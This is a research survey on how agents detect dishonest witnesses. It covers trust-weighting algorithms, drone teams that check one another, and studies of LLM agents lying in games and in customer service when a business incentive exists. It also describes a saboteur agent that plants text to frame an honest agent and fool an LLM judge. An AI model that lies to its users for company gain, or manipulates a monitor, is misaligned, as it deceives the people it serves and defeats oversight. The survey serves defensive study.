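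Some agents became more truthful with experience but no more cooperative. Claude-Opus-4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma and only 6% in the second, after which the rate stayed between 12% and 28%. Its payoff remained at about 2, the amount each diner gets when everyone orders the expensive dish. The agents had mostly stopped promising to order the cheap one. Their average trust in one another rose from 1.00 to 2.92 over the ten rounds, so the ratings reflected how credible the agents were rather than how much they gained from one another.

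Llama-4-Maverick agents did the reverse, announcing expensive dishes but ordering cheap ones, and earned 2.99 each. A listener who knew this pattern could have inferred their orders by inverting their announcements, as with a witness who always inverts its ratings.

Believing announcements can lower an agent's earnings in groups that mix models. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama agent grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. According to Shi and colleagues, Llama behaved as if announcements were commitments, whereas the other models did not treat them as binding. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, although every agent received its own trust ratings before each round. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing the others.

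The result depends on the make-up of the group. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents. The payoff gaps were also much smaller in some other games, including weakest link.

### Do listeners notice?

In the party game Werewolf, villagers try to vote out the few players who are secretly wolves, while the wolves try to avoid suspicion. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play the game and judge whether one another's statements were deceptive. Their overall accuracy was 52%. This figure is hard to give much weight, because a statement counted as deceptive if the speaker admitted it in a private note, and because the paper gives the wolves' rate of deception as 31% in one place and as 56 statements out of 74 (about 76%) in another.

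Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured listeners' beliefs instead. From 200 games, they took 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They showed the game up to each message to 40 configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and had each one play a villager. Each configuration rated the accuser and the target from −3 (a villager) to +3 (a wolf), read the message, and stated how much it changed each rating.

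The listeners had some idea who the wolves were before reading the message. The smallest models rated their suspicion of true wolves 0.80 points higher than their suspicion of true villagers, and the gap was around 1.3 points for models with more than ten billion parameters. But when a listener already trusted the accuser, a wolf's accusation was about as persuasive as a villager's, raising suspicion of the target by 0.96 points compared with 0.94. Making the accusation also lowered suspicion of a trusted accuser by about half a point, so a trusted wolf can use a false accusation to damage an opponent and improve its own standing.

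Listeners were less swayed by accusations from a wolf they already distrusted. Such an accusation raised suspicion of the target by only 0.14 on average. Among models with at least thirty billion parameters, it lowered suspicion of the target by 0.12 and raised suspicion of the accuser by 0.47. But these models were no better than small ones at doubting a wolf they trusted.

Yang and colleagues sort the accusations by the accuser's team, even though a villager can accuse another villager by mistake and a wolf can truthfully accuse a fellow wolf, so this is not quite a test of lie detection. They also tested no closed models from the leading companies, and they point out that Werewolf may make listeners unusually credulous because accusations are so prominent in it.

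Lies may also be hard to notice because they are vague. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents based on Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a spaceship's crew. The impostors mostly hedged and rarely stated an outright falsehood. They became more deceptive under social pressure, but deception was not reliably linked to winning. A learner that marks each report as true or false would find few statements it could mark in these conversations.

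### How far the rates carry over

None of these percentages measures how often deployed agents lie. The agents playing wolves and impostors had roles that require deception. Shi and colleagues told their agents to maximise their outcome. They also asked them to plan their action and their announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The researchers warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. KnownLieBench is closer to ordinary work, but its lying rates cover only cases where a lie would benefit the company.

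None of the studies measures what share of conversations involve such a conflict. If 1% do, and agents lie in 24% of those, the conflicts produce lies in about 0.24% of all conversations. If half do, the figure is 12%. Agents might also lie more or less often with real customers than in a simulation.

The evidence that incentives cause lying is much stronger. KnownLieBench tested the same models on the same cases with and without the business objective. The lying rate was at most 2.1% without it and averaged about 24% with it. The incentive can be ordinary, since many companies would want a service agent to keep costs down. In the drone task, a personal score that ranked below the team's was apparently enough to cause lying.

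Because an agent's honesty can depend on its incentives, its past honesty may not predict how honest it will be in a different setting. GPT-5.2 kept about 85% of its announcements in the weakest-link game and about 3% in the diner's dilemma. A learner that used the first game to estimate GPT-5.2's credibility in the second would have been badly wrong, even if it had recorded every announcement and action correctly.

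## Can a learner weigh witnesses by their track record?

If a witness's incentives stay roughly the same, a learner can compare each report with the outcome and adjust how much it trusts the witness next time. The learner doesn't need to know why the witness was wrong, only how often and by how much.

### Halving the weight of a wrong witness

The simplest version is the weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Suppose the bakery has a standing order with North Mill, and each evening ten witnesses predict whether the next delivery will be on time. The learner proceeds as follows:

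1. It gives every witness a weight of 1.
2. It adds up the weights behind "on time" and behind "late", and adopts the answer with the larger total.
3. When the delivery is due, it sees which answer was right and halves the weight of every witness who was wrong.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 each day with the new weights.

Suppose nine witnesses always lie and the tenth is always right. The liars win the first vote by 9 to 1. Their combined weight halves after each of the first four votes, to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then about 0.56, while the tenth witness's weight stays at 1. The learner is therefore wrong on the first four votes and right on every later one.

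A short argument limits the number of mistakes in general. Whenever the learner is wrong, the witnesses who were wrong with it hold at least half of the total weight, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. With n witnesses the total starts at n, and after M mistakes by the learner it is at most n(3/4)^M. If the best witness has made m mistakes, its weight is (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. Hence (1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, and solving for M gives

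M ≤ (m + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log₂ n)

If the best of ten witnesses makes three mistakes, the learner makes at most about 15, however long the process runs. With a thousand witnesses, it makes at most 31.

The argument works even if most witnesses are dishonest, but at least one must have a good record. If even the best witness is wrong on 30% of days, the bound allows the learner to be wrong on about 72% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. The learner also needs prompt feedback. If it takes ten days to find out how a delivery went, a liar can mislead it ten times before losing any weight. Without a standing order, a smear could cut off the feedback altogether, as happened with West Mill.

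The bound also assumes a fixed set of witnesses. If the nine liars open new accounts every day and the learner gives each account a weight of 1, they win every vote by 9 to 1. If newcomers instead get the average weight of the existing witnesses, the liars' combined weight settles at about 1.64 against the honest witness's 1, so they still win every vote. Under this rule, liars who keep opening new accounts win whenever they outnumber perfectly accurate witnesses by more than two to one.

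### From votes to testimony

Witnesses often report a degree of trust rather than a yes or no, and some know more than others. Yu and Singh therefore adapted the method to testimony given as three numbers that add up to 1. A witness might commit 0.8 to "trustworthy", nothing to "untrustworthy", and leave 0.2 undecided. The learner multiplies the first two numbers by the witness's weight and adds whatever this removes to the undecided share. At a weight of 0.5, the testimony becomes 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The learner thus treats a discounted witness as one who knows little, and does not turn its praise into criticism. It then merges the testimonies with Dempster's rule, which multiplies the compatible shares, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest.

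After dealing with the partner, the learner turns each testimony into a probability p. It adds the undecided share u to the share for "trustworthy" and divides by 1 + u, which gives 1/1.2, or 0.83, for the original testimony above. If the learner's own rating of the partner is ρ, it multiplies the witness's weight by

1 − |p − ρ| / 2

If the partner turned out to deserve 0.2, the witness keeps 68% of its weight. A witness that is as wrong as possible loses half its weight, as in the original algorithm.

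The change can also make honest witnesses gradually lose their influence. Shrinking everyone's weight does no harm in a vote, where only relative weights matter, but here the weight determines how much of the testimony is used, and it never rises. A witness that is off by 0.1 each time keeps only 36% of its weight after twenty comparisons.

Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, of whom ten inverted their ratings, ten exaggerated praise and ten exaggerated criticism. The average gap between predicted and true ratings fell from about 0.31 to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and to below 0.05 after 8,000. One randomly chosen agent asked for help in each round, so each agent had made about 80 requests by then. By round 5,000 the inverters' average weight had fallen from 1 to about 0.2, while the honest witnesses' weights had hardly changed. Consulting six witnesses instead of one reduced the error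 only from 20% to 17%, so learning whom to believe reduced the error much more than consulting more witnesses.

The exaggerators were hard to tell from honest witnesses because they exaggerated so little, which also meant that they did little damage. With α = 0.1, an exaggerator reports a true 0.5 as 0.55, which reduces its weight by 2.5%. The population was easy in other respects too, since 70% of the agents were honest and every liar kept to one way of lying.

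### How large an error counts as a lie

In *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Huynh (2006) added a credibility component to FIRE, the model that combines direct experience with witnesses' reports. The learner rates a witness's reporting as it would any other service. Ratings in FIRE run from −1 to 1. If the witness's rating of a partner differs from the learner's own by less than a tolerance threshold, the learner scores the report as 1 minus the difference, and otherwise as −1. The witness's credibility is the average of these scores, with more weight on recent ones, and the learner ignores any witness whose average is zero or less.

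Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the value Huynh used. A report that is off by 0.2 scores 0.8, and one that is off by 0.6 scores −1. If a witness's honest reports score 0.8 each and its lies score −1, a witness who lies a quarter of the time averages 0.35 and still has some influence, while one who lies three-quarters of the time averages −0.55 and has none. The average falls to zero when about 44% of the reports are lies.

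Lowering the threshold catches more of the moderate liars but also penalizes more honest witnesses who happened to see a partner on an unusually good or bad day. Huynh picked 0.5 because honest ratings in the simulation never differed by more than that. A real learner wouldn't know this, and the thesis later proposes a way to learn the threshold from how much partners' performance varies.

FIRE scores an agent separately as a witness and as a referee. A referee writes references that a partner collects and shows to prospective customers. Because these references are public, Huynh expects an agent to lie more often in the private reports it gives as a witness, where fewer agents can catch it.

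In the tests, the share of lying witnesses ranged from none to all. FIRE's learners outperformed those using SPORAS, a central reputation system that can't filter out false ratings, at every level of lying, and they stayed ahead when the liars lied only 25% or 75% of the time. When every witness rated every partner too low, SPORAS's performance fell only a little, because the good partners still ranked above the bad ones. When every witness exaggerated, FIRE's learners started well by choosing the partners with the highest scores. But after they experienced those partners' real performance, untried partners looked better, since their scores rested entirely on inflated reports. The learners' results got worse as they tried these partners, until they had caught enough witnesses exaggerating to disregard the reports.

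*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) computes a witness's credibility as a probability. Patel, Teacy and colleagues had already designed the model to draw on third parties when the learner lacks its own experience (*A Probabilistic Trust Model for Handling Inaccurate Reputation Sources*). According to Zhang, the learner looks for other partners whom the witness rated about as highly as the new partner, and checks how its own dealings with them went.

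For instance, a witness rates a new mill between 0.8 and 1. The learner has placed ten orders with mills that the witness rated similarly, and nine arrived on time. Under the beta distribution from the first section, the probability that such mills have an on-time rate between 0.8 and 1 is 0.68, which the learner uses as the witness's credibility. If only four orders had arrived on time, the probability would be 0.002, and the learner would give the report almost no weight. The check requires some shared history, so it is weakest for a newcomer.

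### Judging witnesses by how helpful they are

A learner may also decide whether to believe an agent by how it has behaved as a partner. *Believing others* (Sen, 2002) tested this in a simulation where 100 agents each deliver 500 packages from a central depot. An agent can save time by asking another to take its package along. Each agent keeps a balance for every other agent, equal to the time the other has saved it minus the time it has spent helping the other. The higher the balance, the more likely it is to agree to the other's next request. Selfish agents ask for help but never give any.

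Agents that shared their balances identified the selfish ones early, but the selfish agents could respond by lying. Some reversed the sign of the balance they reported for any agent that had helped them. This did little harm until about half of the agents were liars, at which point the helpful agents stopped helping one another. Colluding liars also praised agents that had never helped them, and they overwhelmed the others once they made up more than 20% of the population. Agents that believed every report did about 75% more work than if they had delivered only their own packages.

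Sen's remedy was to count only balances reported by agents with whom the learner had a positive balance. With half the population colluding, helpful agents then needed 1,630 units of time on average and liars 1,944, compared with about 2,000 for an agent working alone, so the liars gained almost nothing. They still had a slight advantage when each agent had only a few packages to deliver, because they could exploit many agents before their reputation spread.

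This rule never compares a report with an outcome. It works because every liar in the simulation is also unhelpful, which Sen states as an assumption. North Mill, the punctual supplier that wants to damage South Mill's reputation, would pass the test. Sen suggests that a helpful agent might lie to give another helpful agent a bad name and so keep more of that agent's time for itself. Sen proposes learning helpfulness and truthfulness separately, as FIRE does.

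### A simple method against complicated ones

In 2019, Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles, in *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish*, argued that much of this machinery is unnecessary. Their method, ITEA, is a close relative of weighted majority. Each witness gives every partner a score f between 0 and 1. The learner takes the weighted average of the scores for each partner, deals with the partner whose average is highest, and records the outcome o as 1 for success or 0 for failure. It then multiplies each witness's weight by

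exp(−η (f − o)²)

where η sets how fast it learns. With 100 witnesses and 50 deals, the recommended η is about 0.86. If the partner succeeds, a witness who gave it 0 keeps 42% of its weight and one who gave it 0.9 keeps 99%. The learner keeps a separate set of weights for each partner, so a witness who lies only about a rival loses credibility only on that subject.

With K witnesses and T deals, a learner that weighs witnesses by their track record is guaranteed a total error at most √(T ln K / 2) above the best witness's. For 100 witnesses, that is 0.21 per deal over 50 deals and 0.02 per deal over 5,000. The guarantee covers only predictions about partners the learner deals with, not the choice of partner.

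Parhizkar and colleagues compared ITEA with TRAVOS, Yu's Actor-Critic Trust model (ACT), the statistical model HABIT, and MET, which evolves a network of trusted witnesses. One learner with no experience used the advice of 100 witnesses to choose among ten partners whose reliability ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows the share of deals that failed before the learner reached 50 successes, when 90% of the witnesses were deceptive.

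| What the deceptive witnesses do | ITEA | TRAVOS | MET | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give random scores to about half the partners | 15% | 16% | 15% | 17% |
| Give random scores to all partners | 17% | 17% | 29% | 25% |
| Call every partner bad | 15% | 15% | 13% | 20% |
| Call every partner good | 16% | 15% | 13% | 43% |
| Smear only the good partners | 62% | 59% | 60% | 53% |
| Praise only the bad partners | 23% | 21% | 59% | 60% |

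When nine out of ten witnesses were deceptive, ITEA failed in 15% of its deals. That is almost as good as always choosing the best of the ten partners, which would fail in about 14%, while choosing at random would fail in half. But much of that success doesn't depend on identifying liars. If 90 witnesses rate every partner 0 and ten tell the truth, a partner with a reliability of 0.9 gets an average rating of 0.09 and one with 0.4 gets 0.04, so the ranking is correct before the learner adjusts any weights. ITEA's estimates of the partners' reliability were still far off in this setting, with an average error of 0.38.

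Selective smears reverse the ranking. The deceptive witnesses now rate the 0.9 partner 0 but truthfully rate the 0.4 partner 0.4, so the averages are 0.09 and 0.4. The learner chooses the worse partner and finds that everyone told the truth about it. It never deals with the better one, so the witnesses never lose weight for lying. A learner that chose a 0.4 partner every time would fail in 60% of deals, very close to the results in the table. When only 40% of witnesses smear, the 0.9 partner's average is 0.54, so the learner chooses it, and ITEA's failure rate drops to 16%. False praise for bad partners is easier to correct because the learner acts on it and discovers that it was false.

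A learner could protect itself by occasionally trying a partner with a bad reputation. The experiment didn't allow this, because the learner always had to choose the partner with the highest score from reports.

ITEA's main advantage is efficiency. It took 0.23 seconds for 50 deals, compared with 11 for TRAVOS and 54 for MET, and it doesn't need to store old reports. Parhizkar and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the partners in the test. MET beat TRAVOS in its original evaluation, which used one fixed set of partners, but the two performed about equally well over 100 random sets.

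### Reading a liar in reverse

All of these methods give less weight to a witness with a bad record. BLADE, a model that Regan, Poupart and Cohen published in 2006, instead learns how each witness's ratings correlate with the learner's own experience and reinterprets the ratings accordingly. It can therefore learn as much from a witness who inverts 90% of their reports as from one who is right 90% of the time. A learner that could only discount reports would ignore the witness who inverts them.

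Reinterpretation also makes exaggerators' reports usable. A learner that has worked out how much a witness inflates its ratings can recover 0.4 from the reported 0.55 in the second section.

The drawback is that the witness may change its habit. If the inverter starts telling the truth, a learner that still reverses its statements will be confidently wrong nearly every time, while a learner that ignores it will be unaffected. A witness that knows how the learner interprets its statements can even mislead the learner by telling the truth.

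HABIT extends BLADE by also looking for patterns across groups of partners. In the 2019 comparison, it did clearly worse than the other methods in every setting except one. When witnesses selectively smeared good partners, HABIT beat every other method by a wide margin. Reinterpretation may explain this success, since a score of 0 from these witnesses is a sign of a good partner, but Parhizkar and colleagues did not test this. They suspect that HABIT's strength comes from how it uses direct experience.

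### Witnesses who build up credit

A witness can also tell the truth until the learner believes it and then start lying. If the learner scores credibility with the beta formula, counting accurate reports as successes, a witness with 20 honest reports scores 21/22, or about 0.95. After L lies the score is 21/(22 + L), which falls below 0.5 only at the 21st lie, so each honest report offsets roughly one later lie.

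The usual countermeasure is a forgetting factor. Before adding each new observation, the learner multiplies its old counts by a number below 1, such as 0.9. Twenty honest reports then count as only 8.8. If the witness starts lying, its score falls below 0.5 at the sixth lie, when the honest count has shrunk to 4.67 and the lie count has reached 4.69.

The drawback is that a forgetting factor of 0.9 limits the learner's memory to the equivalent of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 reports, so honest mistakes weigh more. A single error after 100 accurate reports lowers the score from 0.990 to 0.981 with a plain count, but from 0.92 to 0.83 with forgetting. If a witness errs at random a fifth of the time, its score keeps fluctuating around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, however many reports the learner receives. Forgetting also lets a witness that has lied for a long time bring its score back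 above 0.5 with only seven honest reports.

In weighted majority, by contrast, a witness's weight never rises above its starting value of 1. Even after a thousand correct predictions, the first lie halves it. But honest witnesses make occasional mistakes. If each has been wrong three times, each has a weight of 1/8, and a careful impostor with a perfect record counts for as much as eight of them. Three lies would reduce the impostor's weight to 1/8 as well.

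Forgetting doesn't help against a single well-timed lie. Zhang's list of dishonest sellers' tricks includes behaving well in small sales in order to cheat in a large one, and cheating just before leaving the market. Witnesses can do the same. All the scores above count a false report about one sack of flour as heavily as one about a year's supply, and losing credibility doesn't punish a witness that is about to leave.

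### How the models fare under attack

Zhang also tested three other models in the simulated market from the second section, and ran six attacks against all four. The index again runs from −1, when honest buyers always choose the dishonest dominant seller, to 1, when they always choose the honest one. It can slightly exceed those limits because the number of purchases varies by chance. In a camouflage attack, the liars rate the smaller sellers fairly before they start lying. In the three majority attacks, 14 of the 20 buyers, instead of six, are liars.

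| Attack | Beta with filter | iCLUB | TRAVOS | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lying | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Camouflage | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| New accounts every day | −0.48 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Majority, constant lying | −0.98 | −0.09 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Majority, camouflage | −0.63 | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.67 |
| Majority, new accounts | −0.60 | −0.16 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

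iCLUB keeps only the witnesses whose ratings cluster with the learner's own. The Personalized model compares a witness with the learner's own experience where the two have rated enough of the same sellers, and otherwise with the majority view. Both are fairly safe as long as they can use direct experience, and both become vulnerable when they have to fall back on a majority that lies.

Camouflage by a minority did little harm, and Parhizkar and colleagues likewise found that it hardly changed failure rates. Camouflage by a majority defeated TRAVOS, because the liars' early honesty left them with a credibility slightly above 0.5. Zhang calls the weakness "soft punishment". Suppose 14 liars have a credibility of 0.4 and six honest witnesses have 0.6, and each has rated an honest seller once. The liars' bad ratings carry a total weight of 5.6 and the good ratings 3.6, so the seller scores only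 0.41. With credibilities of 0.1 and 0.9, it would score 0.73. Halving a witness's weight after each mistake separates the groups much faster. If all the witnesses started with equal weights, the six honest witnesses would outvote the 14 liars once each liar had made two mistakes.

Zhang obtained a similar effect by combining models. The learner first discards every witness whose credibility is below 0.5 and then filters the remaining ratings. Personalized followed by the beta filter scored at least 0.87 under all six attacks, and TRAVOS followed by iCLUB scored at least 0.91. TRAVOS followed by the beta filter still failed against majority camouflage, scoring −0.57, because the liars' credibility was just above the cutoff. The successful combinations may have a similar weakness, because none of the six attacks involved liars who knew the cutoff and tried to stay above it.

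The results of the two comparisons seem to conflict on new accounts. In Zhang's market, a majority of liars with fresh accounts defeated every single model, while Parhizkar and colleagues found that whitewashing caused little trouble on average, even with 90% of witnesses deceptive. The difference is probably due to what the liars said. Zhang's attackers praised the dishonest seller and smeared its honest rival, which reverses the ranking, whereas most of the lies in the 2019 tests still ranked the best partner first. When the deceptive witnesses praised only the bad partners, whitewashing raised ITEA's failure rate from 23% to 55%.

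## Can contradictions between reports expose a liar?

A learner that scores witnesses by their track record has to find out what happened, but it can learn something from a contradiction before then. If one witness says that North Mill's van reached the market at six, and another says that it still hadn't arrived at nine, the learner knows that at least one of them is wrong, even though it hasn't seen the van. It doesn't yet know which one to doubt. But if the second witness also disagrees with three other witnesses about three other vans, while everyone else's accounts are consistent, the second witness is more likely to be wrong.

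A model can learn from contradictions between reports, without labels showing which witness lied, if training penalises it for trusting both witnesses. Each witness gets a trust value between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the size of the contradiction multiplied by both trust values. The penalty is zero if either value is 0, so training reduces it by lowering the trust values.

### Five drones that check one another

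Sulc's drone relay, which nearly always failed when the team believed every report, also has a version with learned trust. Five drones fly over an area of ten by ten units with three unknown obstacles. In each of six steps, every drone reports its position, which other drones it can see, and whether the ground in view is open or obstructed. Three drones are healthy, one is honest but inaccurate, and one is an attacker. The inaccurate drone's position, sightings and map are off by about 0.7 units. The attacker falsely reports that it is next to an obstacle on the course, and reports the obstacle as clear ground.

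If one drone reports an object at a spot and another sees nothing there, the two reports contradict each other only if the second drone could have seen that far. The team therefore first learns how far each drone can see. On calibration flights, each drone reports which of the others it sees, and training fits five sensing ranges to these reports, with an average error of 0.04. This step assumes the reports are honest, so an attacker that lied during calibration could distort the later checks.

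During the relay, a check between drones a and b fails in any of these cases:

- b claims to be at a spot that a can see, and a sees no drone there
- b claims to see a drone at a spot that a can see, and a sees none there
- a and b report the same map cell differently.

Each failed check has a size, and errors of about one unit add very little to it. The penalty for the attacker's lies is therefore much larger than the penalty for the inaccurate drone's mistakes.

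Sulc calls what a drone's own sensors show "knowledge" and what other drones tell it "belief". But for the team as a whole, sensor readings are also just messages that a drone has broadcast. If drone a says it sees nothing where drone b claims to be, either b is lying about its position or a is lying about what it sees. The team has to work out which from the whole pattern of failed checks.

### From contradictions to trust values

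Let M_ab be the size of the failed checks between drones a and b so far, and t_a and t_b their trust values. After each step, the team refits the trust values by gradient descent to make this loss as small as possible:

Σ M_ab t_a t_b + λ Σ (1 − t_b)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of drones and penalises trusting both sides of a contradiction. The second runs over all drones and penalises distrust, because otherwise the team could remove every contradiction by trusting nobody.

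To find the best trust value for one drone b, hold the others fixed. The slope of the loss with respect to t_b is Σ M_ab t_a − 2λ(1 − t_b), where the sum now runs over the other drones a. Setting the slope to zero gives

t_b = 1 − (Σ M_ab t_a) / (2λ)

If the result is negative, the best value is 0. The sum in brackets is b's weighted contradiction, which is how much the others contradict b, each weighted by its own trust. Sulc uses λ = 7, so a weighted contradiction of 7 gives b a trust of 0.5, and one of 14 gives it a trust of 0.

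Suppose the three healthy drones never contradict one another, the inaccurate drone has a contradiction of size 2 with each of them, and the attacker has one of size 8 with each of the other four. If everyone starts with a trust of 1, the weighted contradiction is 10 for each healthy drone, 14 for the inaccurate one and 32 for the attacker. All five lose trust at first, because a contradiction counts against both sides, but the attacker loses it fastest. As its trust approaches 0, the 8 it adds to everyone else's total disappears, and the others regain trust. Trust settles at 0.91 for the healthy drones, 0.61 for the inaccurate one and 0 for the attacker. A toy example in Sulc's code settles at almost the same values, 0.91, 0.61 and 0.003.

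The penalty for distrust lets the inaccurate drone keep some trust. The diplomacy game in the earlier version of Sulc's tutorial had no such penalty. Its loss was the listener's trust multiplied by the gap between promise and action, and a single lie cut trust from 0.92 to almost 0. Honest messages produced no loss, so they did not restore trust. Under that rule, trust in a slightly inaccurate drone would eventually fall to zero, because contradictions would keep lowering it with nothing to raise it again.

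### How the relay went

The team plans its route on a shared map, where each drone's vote on a cell counts in proportion to how much the drone is trusted. Cells that no trusted drone has seen stay unknown, and the planner penalizes routes that cross them. The three most trusted drones then carry the baton, one leg each. Sulc ran 100 rounds with each method of deciding whom to believe.

| Whom the team believes | Relays that reached the goal |
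|---|---|
| It knows every drone's role and the terrain | 100% |
| Learned trust | 99% |
| The three drones with the fewest failed checks | 86% |
| Everyone except the drone with the most failed checks | 34% |
| Everyone | 2% |

Dropping the drone with the most failed checks removed the attacker in 98% of rounds, but the team then trusted the inaccurate drone completely and let it carry the baton. The low success rate in that row is mostly due to this drone missing its handovers. With learned trust, the inaccurate drone's median final trust was 0.53. No healthy drone ended below 0.74 and the attacker never ended above 0.14, so the three carriers were usually the healthy drones.

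Graded trust also lets the team use the inaccurate drone's map without relying on it too much. Suppose only the inaccurate drone and one healthy drone have seen a cell, and they disagree about whether it is blocked. Counting both votes fully would produce a tie, but with weights of 0.91 and 0.61, the healthy drone wins. If only the inaccurate drone has seen a cell, the team can still use its report to plan.

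However, most of the improvement doesn't depend on the exact trust values. Choosing the three drones with the fewest failed checks raises the success rate from 34% to 86%, and Sulc acknowledges that this simple ranking does nearly as well as using the trust values. The ranking does benefit from choosing three drones, which is exactly the number that are healthy.

Sulc also chose λ and the tolerance for small errors using a single seed (the number that determines a simulation's random choices), so the 99% may be somewhat too high. The right λ probably depends on the length of the flight. If M_ab is a running total, doubling the length of the flight in the example above raises the inaccurate drone's contradictions from 2 to 4. With λ still at 7, trust in it falls from 0.61 to 0.19, although the drone is no less accurate.

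### Learning what a contradiction is worth

In the drone experiment, the designer decides how much each kind of failed check counts. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, instead train a neural network to decide this. Their system, NeST-Bayes, builds a graph whose nodes are robots and the objects they report. It links each robot to the objects in its field of view and labels each link "observed" or "missed". It links two robots if they reported the same object, or if one reported an object that the other should have seen but didn't.

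The network passes information along these links several times before it scores each robot and object, so a contradiction can count for less if it comes from a robot that many others contradict. The scores then accumulate over time in beta distributions, like the successes and failures in the flour example. Wang and colleagues claim only that the system needs no trust labels once it is in use, so it is label-free in a weaker sense than Sulc's loss.

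With the "missed" link, a learner can catch some lies of omission. A learner in the flour market can't tell how many of East Mill's late deliveries a witness has left out. But a robot's position and field of view show what it should have reported, so if it fails to report an object in plain sight, it contradicts the robots that did. This only works if the robot's stated position is true. Wang and colleagues assume it is, and note that robots can verify it by locating one another. Sulc's attacker would violate that assumption because it lies about its position.

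Wang and colleagues tested the system against attackers that choose their lies carefully. Before reporting a false object, such an attacker counts the neighbours that can see the spot. Let n₊ be the number that reported the object in the previous step and n₋ the number that didn't. The value of the lie to the attacker is

δ(1 + n₊) − n₋

where δ sets how much it gains from support. With δ = 1, an attacker with one accomplice and three honest onlookers gets 2 − 3 = −1 and keeps quiet. With only one honest onlooker it gets 2 − 1 = 1, so the lie is worth telling. The attackers thus lie where they outnumber the robots that would contradict them. They also hide real objects by a similar calculation, and a cap on the number of lies per step keeps them inconspicuous.

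Under this attack, 98.8% of the robots that NeST-Bayes accepted were honest, and it accepted 93.8% of the honest robots. In a simulated warehouse where shelves and other obstacles often blocked the view, both figures were about 92%. The system kept only 85% of the real objects there, perhaps because fewer robots could confirm each one. Wang and colleagues report that older systems with hand-written rules can fail when there are many attackers or when few robots can check one another.

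A system that checks an agent's reports against a pooled estimate must also exclude that agent's own reports from the estimate. Suppose an attacker has reported a non-existent object ten times, and one honest agent has looked twice and seen nothing. The beta formula gives the object a probability of 1/4 from the honest agent's evidence alone. Including the attacker's ten reports raises this to 11/14, or 0.79, so the lie appears to fit the evidence. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), which concerns agents that pool what their sensors detect, therefore excludes an agent's reports from the estimate used to judge that agent. It also excludes them when calculating the reliability scores that weight the other agents' reports, because the agent could otherwise support its own lies indirectly by endorsing or discrediting its peers' past reports. The estimate still includes reports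 from any accomplice.

### A saboteur that contradicts itself

A single witness can also produce a contradiction. In an experiment from *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, six agents running on the same language model negotiate a $50,000 budget over twelve rounds, and one of them is a saboteur. A fixed language classifier estimates how strongly each message supports the sentence "the budget is fair" and how strongly the message contradicts that sentence.

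The method combines these scores into two limits for each agent. Support sets a lower limit on how true the sentence is according to that agent, and contradiction sets an upper limit. If an agent's messages support the sentence to degree 0.8 and contradict it to degree 0.7, the sentence must be at least 0.8 true and at most 0.3 true. No value satisfies both limits. The lower limit exceeds the upper by 0.5, so the agent's consistency score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Training then adjusts a six-by-six matrix of trust values toward the condition that nobody trusts an agent more than that agent's consistency allows. The agent with the lowest average trust from the others is the suspected saboteur.

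For comparison, the language model that played the agents also read the whole transcript and named a saboteur. Each of five models ran every scenario three times, giving 15 runs per scenario. The table shows how often each method named the right agent.

| What the saboteur does | Trust matrix | Classifier alone | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes sides openly | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Drifts politely, while an honest agent is loud | 12 | 13 | 3 |
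| Drifts politely and plants text that frames an honest agent | 15 | 15 | 5 |

In the second scenario, the judge tended to accuse the loud but honest agent. The classifier compares each message with a fixed sentence, so tone affects it less. In the third scenario, the saboteur's planted text misled the judge in 10 of the 15 runs. However, it could not change the framed agent's consistency score, which depends only on what that agent wrote.

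The classifier did as well without the trust matrix as with it, so the matrix doesn't explain the advantage over the judge. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* acknowledges this and adds that a judge with access to the same classifier would do as well. The protection against planted text also seems to come from scoring each agent separately, which the classifier does without the matrix. The matrix does let a person trace each low trust value to the messages that caused it.

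The judge's weakness also depends on the model. The largest of the five, with 14 billion parameters, found the saboteur in all nine of its runs. The other four, with seven or eight billion parameters, never found it in the second scenario and found it in only two of twelve runs in the third. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well a much larger model would judge.

Sulc ran a related test using stories about who saw an object move. After training a network to work out what each person saw, Sulc changed one person's statement about where the object was to name a wrong container. The person whose statements most contradicted their observations was the one whose statement had been changed in 97% of 200 stories, compared with 20% for a random guess. Only one person in each story was inconsistent, which makes that person easier to find.

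Checking for contradictions can miss a liar that is consistent. A saboteur that calls an unfair budget fair in all twelve rounds gets a perfect consistency score. An honest agent that changes its mind in round six after hearing a good argument looks like one that changes sides to cause trouble. The designer can penalize honest changes of mind less by calculating consistency over only the last four rounds. But in the first scenario, where the saboteur starts cooperating after round eight, this lets the saboteur regain the others' trust. If every round counts, their trust in it stays near 0. As with the forgetting factor for track records, a designer who wants to forgive honest agents must also forgive some liars.

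### When the liars agree

Liars who tell the same lie don't contradict one another. Suppose three liars tell one story and two honest agents tell another, and the contradictions between the two groups are large. The learner can remove all of them by distrusting either group completely. In the drones' loss, each completely distrusted agent adds λ. With λ = 7, distrusting the three liars adds 21 and distrusting the two honest agents adds 14, so the loss is lower when the learner trusts the liars.

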